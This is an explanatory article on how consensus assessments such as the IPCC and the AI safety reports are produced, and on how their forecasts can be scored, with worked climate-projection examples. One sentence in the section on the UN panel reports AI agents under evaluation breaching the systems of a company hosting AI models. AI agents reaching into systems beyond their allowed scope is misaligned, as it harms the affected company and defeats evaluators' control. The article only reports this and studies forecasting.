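# How well consensus scientific assessments forecast, and what their record means for AI safety reports

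## What consensus assessments are and how they are written

A consensus assessment is a report in which a large appointed group of experts jointly states what the published evidence on a subject shows. Governments commission these reports because many of their decisions depend on research that no ministry has the time or the specialists to read. United Nations University (2025) dates the practice to the late 1950s and 1960s. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. Another series covers the ozone layer. Two now cover artificial intelligence: the International AI Safety Report, which began in 2024, and the reports of a 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

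The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls it "plausible" in its executive summary that by 2030 progress in AI capabilities will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which gives it more standing than one commentator's opinion. But the three outcomes cover nearly everything that could happen, and "plausible" doesn't give a probability for any of them. How much a minister should rely on this forecast depends partly on how well such reports have forecast before, and climate science offers decades of evidence on that. It also depends on who wrote the sentence and who could have removed it.

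Assessments contain little or no new research. Their authors read what others have published, judge how good it is and state what it adds up to. A forecast in an assessment is therefore usually somebody else's (a model run, a survey of experts, an extrapolated trend) that the authors thought sound enough to include, and it was made some time before the report appears. Bengio and colleagues departed slightly from this practice in the 2026 edition, drawing on new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts than before.

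### From chapter draft to approved summary

The IPCC's members are governments, but scientists write its reports. A full assessment normally has three volumes, one from each working group, covering the physical science, the impacts of climate change and the ways to limit it. The IPCC's rules of procedure (2013) set out how a volume is produced.

Experts first hold a scoping meeting and draft an outline, and the member governments decide whether to go ahead and on what plan. According to *Governmental Approval*, a Cambridge University Press text on the IPCC, some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage. Then governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's elected officers choose among them, considering expertise, the range of scientific views, region and gender.

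IPCC authors write a first draft, which goes to outside experts, normally for eight weeks. A second draft goes to experts and governments together for at least eight more, and each government sends back one integrated set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who help the authors deal with the comments. These editors can't have written or reviewed the material themselves. Under the rules, authors should identify competing views that have significant scientific support. After the report comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check who asked for which change.

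A published assessment consists of several texts with different levels of endorsement. The chapters are the longest part and are the scientists' own work. Governments "accept" them, which in IPCC usage means that they regard the chapters as comprehensive and balanced but have not discussed them line by line. The cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail". An optional Technical Summary condenses the chapters for specialist readers and is also reviewed. Most officials read the Summary for Policymakers, which in the shortest cases is only a few pages long.

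Governments "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, which is a stricter process than accepting the chapters. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for the draft. Experts and governments review it alongside the second draft of the chapters, governments comment in writing once more, and then their delegates go through it line by line in a plenary session. Under the rules, the chapters' coordinating lead authors should attend to keep the wording consistent with the chapters' findings. Once a working group has approved its summary, the full IPCC cannot change it. Authors may change an accepted chapter where needed to make it consistent with the approved summary, but they must list those changes in writing.

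The process is slow. The IPCC sets aside five to seven working days of plenary for the Synthesis Report, which draws the three volumes together, to go through a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of thirty to fifty. Governments will find the resulting text awkward to dispute because their own delegates let each line pass, which is very useful in a negotiation. But the delegates' approval adds no evidence that a projection of sea level, for example, will come true, and the bargaining may even have changed how the projection is worded.

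### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors must use what the rules call calibrated uncertainty language. The IPCC's guidance note of 2010 gives them two scales for the purpose, and readers often run the two together. The likelihood scale ties ordinary words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
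| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap on purpose, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The most important term for checking forecasts is the *likely range*, which the authors judge to have at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. This is a weaker claim than many readers assume. If authors gave a hundred independent likely ranges and judged them all perfectly, you would still expect up to 34 of them to miss the true value. One miss is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast, and a forecaster whose likely ranges never missed would be making them too wide.

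Confidence is a separate scale with five steps, from very low to very high, and no percentages attached. It expresses how solid a finding is, which authors judge from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among sources (low, medium or high). The IPCC's 2021 report put the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, with high confidence. Here "likely" describes the probability that the true value lies in that range, and "high confidence" describes how well founded that judgement is. Sentences that combine high confidence with a weak verb are easy to misread, because high confidence that something "could" happen is compatible with its being very improbable.

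The minister's word, "plausible", has no place on either scale.

### Assessment without line-by-line approval: ozone

The ozone assessments show that a report can guide a treaty without governments editing it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy ozone, requires governments to review its controls at least every four years in light of current science. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme organise the scientific assessment for that review. Scientists write the chapters, other scientists review them, and the two groups meet to settle the executive summary among themselves. Governments then receive the finished assessment and negotiate the controls.

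### The International AI Safety Report

The AI reports are closer to the ozone model, with a looser idea of agreement. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the first of them in November 2023. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2024), appeared in May 2024 as an interim edition with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, renamed the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates appeared between the full editions, on 15 October and 25 November 2025. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the organisers had concluded that the field moves too fast for one report a year. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025)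 covered only technical safeguards and risk management.

A writing team of more than 30 people, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has full discretion over the content of the 2026 edition. Subject specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society organisations, companies and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers take up comments "where appropriate". Nobody outside the writing team has a veto. The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the developers of the leading systems comment on an assessment of their own products. Governments similarly comment on an assessment of their own emissions at the IPCC, but unlike the companies, they can hold up individual sentences.

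Bengio and colleagues describe the advisory panel as coming from over 30 countries and international organisations. The printed list has 29 countries plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. It includes China but not the United States, which had an official from its Department of Commerce on the panel for the interim edition. British and Canadian institutions run the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The chair bears ultimate responsibility for the report, but the disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government.

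The scope also changed between editions. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A topic's absence from the 2026 edition therefore doesn't mean that the experts had stopped worrying about it.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* states that its authors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and it gives differing views a separate page. On the pace of progress, it reports that some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Reporting this split is more useful for forecasting than a bland compromise because it shows how widely opinions differ. It still falls well short of a probability, since "some experts" might be three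 people or forty, and the reader cannot tell which group is larger.

### The UN panel

The second AI series has a more formal origin. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August as Resolution 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not join. The panel must publish one report a year synthesising existing research, and it can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its remit excludes military uses of AI.

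The UN's *FAQ* on the panel reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly voted to appoint them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

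Their preliminary report came out seventeen weeks later, on 1 July. The two main rounds of review for an IPCC volume normally take sixteen weeks by themselves. The panel produced its first thematic brief even faster, in response to an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version". The web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* lists May 2027 as the date of the next annual edition. Working this fast keeps the evidence current but leaves outsiders less time to find mistakes.

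Governments chose the panel's members, but they do not approve its text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that it had full discretion over the July report's content, and the UN says the findings are not subject to its review or approval. Governments can still influence whether the panel continues to exist, because the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027.

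According to its disclaimer, the preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and that the report plays down the disagreement. They want the panel to publish the threshold at which it declares a consensus, set out minority positions and use calibrated language for uncertainty.

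The complaint is mostly fair. The AI reports record disagreement in the research literature better than disagreement among their own authors. The report lists seven areas in which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, where the report notes that forecasts diverge. But these are mainly gaps in the evidence, and readers can't tell from them whether two members or fifteen dissented from a given finding.

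"Consensus" implies less agreement in the AI reports than it does at the IPCC. An approved line in an IPCC Summary for Policymakers has been through two rounds of comments and a meeting of government delegates, any of whom could object to it. A line in an AI report is the judgement of a writing team or panel, and most of the people named at the front probably find it acceptable. It is therefore weaker evidence of what governments have agreed. It is unclear whether it is also a weaker forecast, because the writers could publish alarming or awkward findings without anyone's permission.

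The two AI series also overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, senior advisers on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, sit on the UN panel, and the panel's July report cites that edition. A warning that appears in both series should therefore count for rather less than two independent opinions.

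## Turning a report's statements into forecasts that can be scored

Most sentences in a consensus assessment aren't forecasts, and the forecasts seldom include everything you need to check them. Intelligence reports have the same problem, but Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored them in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. They took the reports that one intelligence unit produced between March 2005 and December 2011, picked out every judgement about the future, and had subject experts record what happened. This gave them 1,514 forecasts with a numerical probability and a clear outcome. In 94% of these, the probability was above 50% for an event that happened or below 50% for one that didn't. A reader can score a climate or AI assessment in much the same way, using five steps.

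### 1. Sort the statements

Statements that sound alike can need quite different treatment. The examples here are invented.

| Type of statement | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about the present | The glacier has lost a tenth of its area since 1980 | Leave it out, since it is not a forecast |
| Projection | If emissions follow path A, the glacier will lose another fifth by 2040 | Compare with the outcome, after checking whether emissions followed path A |
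| Unconditional forecast | The glacier will lose another fifth by 2040 | Compare with the outcome |
| Likelihood statement | The glacier is likely to lose at least another fifth by 2040 | Score it together with many others |
| Possibility statement | The glacier could disappear by 2040, or its disappearance cannot be ruled out | Count it but don't score it, since any outcome fits |

Real passages mix these types. *Climate change assessments*, the InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC, examined the most talked-about error in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, a passage on Himalayan glaciers. The passage opens with a finding that these glaciers are receding faster than any others. It then gives a very high likelihood that they will disappear by 2035 if warming continues at the current rate. The next sentence forecasts that their area will "likely" shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres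 by the same year. The two forecasts are incompatible, because glaciers that still cover 100,000 square kilometres haven't disappeared. An expert reviewer pointed this out before publication, but the authors didn't change the text.

Statements that something "could" or "might" happen are hard to score. Mandel and Barnes excluded roughly 16% of forecasts from their first study because they used such words, then added them back at 50% as a check. That probability may be fair for a coalition that "could" collapse, but it is far too high for a catastrophe to which the writer would have given 1%. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they could translate only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts into numbers. It seems better to leave vague statements unscored and publish how many there were, because vagueness can protect a report from ever being wrong. Footprint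 News quotes the InterAcademy Council's complaint that IPCC authors could attach high confidence to their statements "by making vague statements that were difficult to refute".

The statements that can be scored aren't typical of the whole report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that forecasters may be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as an AI system's score on a named test by a set year, but poorly calibrated on long, fuzzy ones, such as when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. A good record on a report's precise statements therefore only modestly supports its vague ones.

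### 2. Fix the quantity, the date, the data source and the conditions

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI forecasters on past events, gives every question a resolution rule that names the source used to settle the answer. Old reports rarely include such rules. About 20% of the numerical forecasts in the intelligence reports had no clear outcome, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough.

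The choice of data source can create an error. Climate models usually give air temperature everywhere, while the observed records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues estimate that the warming trend is about 7% lower in the combined measure, so a perfect model would appear to overestimate warming slightly.

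Deadlines need to be strict too. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the AI industry that grades its own predictions, requires each prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, although chips were central to export controls by 2022. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits and 13 were partly right, so its success rate is 48% or 57% depending on whether partial hits earn half credit. A scorer should set scoring rules such as this one before looking at the outcomes.

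For a projection, the scorer must also write down the assumed conditions. Zarnowitz, in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, notes that the public judges economists by accuracy, which doesn't separate a wrong model from wrong assumptions about outside events. The remedy is to score a projection twice, once as published and once with its inputs corrected to their actual values. The first score matters to a minister who acted on the published number, and the second helps someone decide whether to trust the science.

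### 3. Choose a rival forecast

Some things are easy to forecast, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to a forecast's merit. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, defines skill as accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast. The reference forecast is usually that nothing changes or that the past trend continues, and it must be based only on data that existed when the report came out. For yes-or-no events, it is normally the past frequency of such events.

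Hausfather and colleagues compared climate models with a forecast of no change. That was a fair test for models of the early 1970s, when people thought the world had been cooling for some decades. But when a quantity is already known to be rising, a no-change forecast is too easy to beat, and a continuation of the past trend is a better baseline.

### 4. Choose the measure

Suppose a panel forecast the growth of electricity demand over ten years in five countries, giving a best estimate and a likely range for each. All the numbers are invented.

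| Country | Best estimate | Likely range | Past trend continued | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 8–16% | 10% | 9% | +3 |
| B | 20% | 15–25% | 17% | 14% | +6 |
| C | 8% | 5–11% | 10% | 7% | +1 |
| D | 15% | 11–19% | 14% | 17% | −2 |
| E | 10% | 7–13% | 6% | 3% | +7 |

The signed error measures bias:

Mean signed error = sum of (forecast − outcome) ÷ number of forecasts

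The mean signed error here is 15 ÷ 5, or +3 percentage points, so the panel's forecasts were too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a mean of zero can hide large misses. Ignoring the signs gives the mean absolute error, which is 3.8 points here. Where a lower value is worse, as with sea ice, the scorer should reverse the sign of the error before judging whether a report understated the harm.

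Coverage measures the calibration of ranges:

Coverage = number of outcomes inside their ranges ÷ number of ranges

The panel's coverage is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. That is below the 66% implied by "likely", but five ranges are too few to tell whether the panel was overconfident. If each range had exactly a 66% chance of being right, the chance that three or fewer were right would be more than half. Even with twenty independent ranges, anything from 9 to 17 correct would be unsurprising.

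The skill score compares the forecast with its rival:

Skill score = 1 − (forecast's average error ÷ rival's average error)

The panel's forecasts missed by 3.8 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 10 points, so the panel scores 1 − 3.8 ÷ 10 = 0.62 against that baseline. Continuing the past trend would have missed by only 2.6 points, so against that baseline the panel scores 1 − 3.8 ÷ 2.6 = −0.46. The negative score means that continuing the trend would have been more accurate than the panel's forecasts.

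Probabilities need the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = sum of (probability − outcome)² ÷ number of forecasts

Suppose a report gives four events probabilities of 90%, 70%, 70% and 20%, and only the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.04, and their mean is about 0.16. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The report's mean error is 37% lower than that, so its skill score is 0.37. The method comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* by Brier (1950), a US Weather Bureau meteorologist. In his example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for giving a 30% chance every time. He counted rain and no rain separately, which doubles both figures. IPCC terms cover ranges, so the scorer has to pick a number. For "likely", which spans 66% to 100%,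 one could use 83% and check that the conclusion also holds at 66%.

Anyone can get a good score on rare events by always answering "almost certainly not." *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only guesses at the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips gets a better (lower) score, about 0.1. Anyone scoring a report on severe risks should therefore score its rare events separately.

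A good Brier score doesn't prove that forecasts are well calibrated. To test calibration, the scorer groups forecasts by stated probability and checks how often the events in each group happened. When Mandel and Barnes did this, the average probability almost exactly matched the overall frequency of events, so the analysts had no overall bias. But they were underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50%, especially on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. "Too cautious" can therefore mean that a report's estimates of harm are too low, or that its probabilities are too close to 50% or its ranges too wide, and a report can have the first fault without the second or the reverse.

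A panel could also get perfect coverage by making its ranges enormous. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Sharpness is how narrowly a forecast concentrates on particular outcomes. It depends on the forecast alone, so a reader can judge it on the day of publication. They simulated 10,000 forecasts each from several imaginary forecasters. One used all the current information and another ignored it, issuing the same broad forecast every time, but a standard calibration check did not distinguish between them.

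In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues offer a practical test of sharpness, which is whether a forecast's ranges are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast, such as one based on long-run records. By that standard, a forecast that AI may do anything from stalling to exceeding humans has no sharpness, because it covers every outcome and can't be wrong. It may be an honest admission of ignorance, but it deserves no credit when one of those outcomes occurs.

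### 5. Count forecasts that share a cause of error once

If a single recession cut electricity demand in countries B and E, the table counts the panel's failure to foresee it as two mistakes. Treating B and E as one forecast with an error of +6.5 lowers the mean signed error from +3 to about +2.1 and raises coverage from 60% to 75%.

The effect grows with the number of forecasts. If errors have an average correlation of r, then n forecasts carry about as much information on average bias as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured these correlations for three AI models by comparing their signed errors across 568 questions. Assessments seldom contain enough forecasts to measure correlations this way, so the scorer has to use judgement to group related forecasts. Figures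 for 2030, 2050 and 2100 from one model run belong in the same group, as do forecasts from two reports that rely on the same survey.

### The revision test

Many forecasts concern dates too far off to score. But if successive reports estimate the same quantity, the revisions can reveal a fault before the outcome is known. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it reflects all the information available at the time.

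*Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) explains why earlier revisions to a good forecast shouldn't predict later ones. The last estimate in a series is the outcome itself, so the error in any earlier estimate equals the sum of all the revisions that follow it. If the forecaster used all the evidence, nobody could have predicted that error from information available at the time, including past revisions. The estimates in a good series should therefore move both up and down on their way to the outcome.

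Suppose five successive reports estimate the same future quantity at 10, 12, 14, 17 and 19. After the third, a reader could have guessed that the next estimate would be higher, so their authors were underusing their evidence. Estimates of 10, 16, 13, 20 and 19 also rise from 10 to 19, but the earlier estimates don't show which way the next one will move.

Forecasters often smooth their revisions. In 50 of Nordhaus's 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus, and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, consistent with a dislike of large, sudden changes. However, *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?* (Messina,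 Sinclair and Stekler, 2014) found no smoothing by the US Federal Reserve's staff, who sometimes revised too far instead.

A run of revisions in one direction can also happen by chance. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that one late shock can leave every earlier forecast of an event on the same side of the outcome. The IPCC's six assessments of the physical science from 1990 to 2021 allow only five revisions of any one estimate. If revisions were independent and equally likely to go up or down, all five would go the same way one time in sixteen. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) shows that pooling several forecast events makes the test more powerful when each has few revisions. The errors in the pooled quantities must still have separate causes, and each quantity's definition and assumed conditions must stay the same from one report to the next.

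### Common mistakes in scoring

Choosing a convenient start year can change the verdict on a forecast. If a quantity rises by 0.2 units per decade, a ten-year comparison that starts in a year 0.2 units above the trend and ends in a year on the trend shows no rise. Hausfather and colleagues avoid this problem by starting at each projection's publication date and comparing trends instead of single years.

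Scoring a forecast over too short a period is a harder mistake to avoid, because people want a verdict on the latest report. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because the ten years to 2017 were too few to draw useful conclusions from. Even the 2001 report's skill score of 0.81 had an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 0.98. The time needed depends on how large the expected change is relative to ordinary fluctuations, so a forecast of a quantity that doubles every year can be scored much sooner than a forecast of global temperature.

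Specialists, too, sometimes mistake scenarios for predictions. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a scenario "is not a forecast", and a projection becomes a forecast only when somebody labels it "most likely". But *“Prediction” or “Projection”?* reports that about 29% of the climate scientists surveyed associated projections with probable developments. A critic who points out that the highest emissions scenario gave too much warming may have shown only that emissions followed a different path. Defenders can also misuse scenarios by publishing a wide range of them and later pointing to whichever one fitted.

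Treating a 66% range as a guarantee leads to errors in both scoring and planning. Even well-judged likely ranges can miss about a third of the time, so a critic of a long report can nearly always find a miss to cite. An engineer who builds a sea wall to the top of a likely range accepts up to a 17% chance that the sea will rise higher, if misses are equally likely above and below the range.

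## Temperature projections: separating wrong inputs from wrong science

A temperature projection combines a forecast of forcing with a forecast of how much the planet will warm in response, and either can be wrong. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²), caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine airborne particles, most of which cool the planet) and other drivers. It depends largely on what people burn and regulate, while the response depends on physics.

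### Scoring 17 projections twice

Hausfather and colleagues looked for projections from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and carbon dioxide concentrations. They found 14 in 11 papers and added the main projections from the IPCC's reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. They compared each one with five temperature records, from its publication to 2017 or its end date, whichever came first. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

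Ten of the 17 projections passed. Four projected too much warming, including Scenarios A and B from a 1988 paper by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues. Three projected too little, including Scenario C from the same paper.

However, eight of the 17 had assumed forcing that grew significantly faster or slower than it really did. The second test therefore ignores the pace of warming and asks how much warming came with each unit of forcing. It uses the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The version implied by a projection, or by the observations, is:

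Implied transient climate response = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ ΔF

ΔT and ΔF are the changes in global temperature and human-caused forcing over the same period. Dividing ΔT by ΔF gives the warming per W/m², which Hausfather and colleagues estimate as the slope of a regression of temperature on forcing. They leave volcanoes and the sun out of ΔF because temperature doesn't change as suddenly as forcing does after an eruption. Multiplying the slope by F₂ₓ, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide (fixed at 3.7 W/m²), converts it to degrees per doubling.

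As a rough example, human-caused forcing grew by about 0.41 W/m² per decade between 1990 and 2017, while temperature rose by about 0.2 °C per decade. The implied response is 3.7 × 0.2 ÷ 0.41, or about 1.8 °C.

On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The exceptions were Scenario C and a 1970 projection by Mitchell, which showed too much warming for their forcing, and a 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider, which showed too little. *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2019) traces the 1971 error mainly to two physical processes missing from the model. Schneider redid the calculation with another colleague in 1981 and came much closer.

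The correction helped less than the rise from ten passes to 14 suggests. The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, because the correction improved some projections and worsened others. Uncertainty about the true forcing also widens the confidence intervals, which makes it easier for a projection to pass. The skill score of Manabe's 1970 projection fell from 0.84 to 0.51 after the correction, with an uncertainty range that reached below zero, but the projection still counted as consistent.

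These 14 successes are also not independent. Three of the 17 projections are scenarios run on one model, and all 17 were tested against the same temperature record over overlapping years. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a proposed standard test for climate models, notes that the whole field has few chances to test models on data their builders had not seen, because observations of long-term change are sparse.

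### Hansen's Scenario B

Hansen presented his 1988 projections in testimony to the US Congress, and people have argued about them ever since. His paper said that Scenario A would eventually be "on the high side of reality", called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible" and based Scenario C on a drastic cut in emissions. Scenario B is therefore the fairest one to score as a forecast.

From 1988 to 2017 it gave about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because Hansen and colleagues expected too much methane and too many halocarbons (the family of industrial gases that includes the ozone-depleting ones). If warming is proportional to forcing, the error in the inputs can be divided out:

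1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21

About 21% of excess warming remains attributable to the model's physics. That is within the uncertainty, so Hausfather and colleagues class the model's response as consistent with observations. The skill scores support this conclusion, rising from 0.48 to 0.79. Under economist Matthew Lilley's interpretation of the scores, quoted in Bet On It's *Epstein Audit I*, 0.79 means the trend was off by about 21%.

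The same correction fails for Scenario C, whose score drops from 0.66 to 0.28. Its forcing stays roughly flat after 2000, but oceans take decades to respond fully to past forcing, so the model keeps warming. Dividing that warming by a near-zero increase in forcing makes the model look far too sensitive.

Scenario B is also closer to observations in more recent data. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists update every year, gives an observed trend of 0.23 °C per decade from 1984 to 2025, against projected trends of 0.35 for Scenario A, 0.29 for B and 0.15 for C. Scenario B's trend is therefore about 26% too high, roughly half the earlier excess. The excess is smaller partly because this comparison starts in an earlier year and uses a single temperature record, and partly because recent years have been hot.

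### The IPCC's projections

The first three IPCC reports used simple models tuned to match more complex ones, and the 2007 report used the average of many complex models. Hausfather and colleagues scored each report from the year shown to 2017:

| IPCC report | Skill as published | Skill with forcing corrected | Uncertainty as published | Uncertainty when corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.29 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
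| 1995 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.95 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| 2001 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.15 to 0.98 | −0.13 to 0.98 |
| 2007 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.92 | 0.37 to 0.93 |

The correction makes a large difference only to the 1990 report. According to Hausfather and colleagues, its projected forcing grew 55% faster than observed forcing. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the 2021 report, puts the increase to 2017 at 1.6 W/m² projected and 1.1 observed, a gap of about 45%, though both figures are rounded. The 1990 report's raw score of 0.63 implies warming about 37% too fast. Dividing 1.37 by 1.55 gives about 0.88, so the published projection was too hot even though the model behind it seems to have warmed slightly too little for the forcing it used.

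The 1995 report instead projected too little warming, at 0.13 °C per decade when about 0.19 occurred. The 2001 projection almost exactly matched the observed 0.17. These later scores are less impressive than they look, because by then a forecast of no change was easy to beat.

In 2012 David Frame and Dáithí Stone tested the 1990 report in a different way. According to Skeptical Science's *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming*, they ran a simple model much like the original with the actual greenhouse gas forcing, and compared its output with the observed warming of 0.39 ± 0.20 °C. They also measured how far temperature drifts by itself, using 587 stretches of 21 years from model runs with no change in forcing. The drift was about 0.19 °C in either direction, so natural variation alone was very unlikely to explain the warming.

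The press reported this as a triumph for the IPCC. *IPCC plus 20*, in Maclean's, was less enthusiastic. It noted that the 1990 report had projected 0.7 to 1.5 °C of warming by 2030, and that 0.35 to 0.39 °C had occurred in the first twenty years. Half the projected warming, for half the period, is 0.35 to 0.75 °C, so observed warming was at the very bottom of the range. But with an uncertainty of 0.20 °C, twenty years were too few to distinguish a good projection from one that was a third too high. Frame and Stone provide strong evidence that the 1990 report was right to predict warming, but much weaker evidence on whether it predicted the right amount.

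The IPCC's 2021 report expressed only medium confidence that past temperature projections were consistent with observations, citing limited evidence. It also checked the regional projections that the IPCC had made with low confidence in 1990. Southern Europe, South Asia and the Sahel have warmed within the projected range, while warming in Australia and central North America has been at or below it.

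### Objections to the correction

Correcting a projection's inputs can explain why it missed, and can also reveal that it was right because two errors cancelled. Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 as published but 0.41 after correction, because its model was too sensitive and its assumed forcing too weak. Several other 1970s projections had a milder form of this problem. They counted carbon dioxide but no other gases, and assumed that the ocean does not delay the atmosphere's adjustment.

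The economist Ross McKitrick criticized both tests. On the first, he argued that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had steepened the observed trend by cooling the start of the comparison period. He said the trend was also distorted by El Niño events, when warm water in the tropical Pacific raises global temperature for a year or so. When he removed these effects, the trend for 1988 to 2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. After this adjustment, Scenario B and the 1990 IPCC projection were significantly too warm, and the 1995 projection was significantly too cool. This is a fair criticism of comparisons that start around 1990, though by McKitrick's own figures the adjustment makes little difference to those starting after 1995.

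McKitrick objected to the regression used in the second test. Ordinary regression is unreliable for a series that climbs the way human-caused forcing does, and it can make two rising series appear tightly linked when they are not. He instead regressed yearly changes in one series on yearly changes in the other. The confidence intervals were wide enough to include zero, so he too found no significant difference between models and observations. He concluded that the series were too short to measure the climate's response.

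The physical argument in the original paper answers part of this criticism. Hausfather and colleagues expect warming to be proportional to forcing when forcing grows slowly and the deep ocean has hardly warmed, so they did not infer the link just from the fact that both rose. This argument doesn't answer McKitrick's charge that their intervals are too narrow. Schmidt, a co-author, adds that equal amounts of forcing from different sources have slightly different effects, and that the true forcing is uncertain, mainly because of aerosols. The corrected scores are best treated as less precise than their published ranges suggest.

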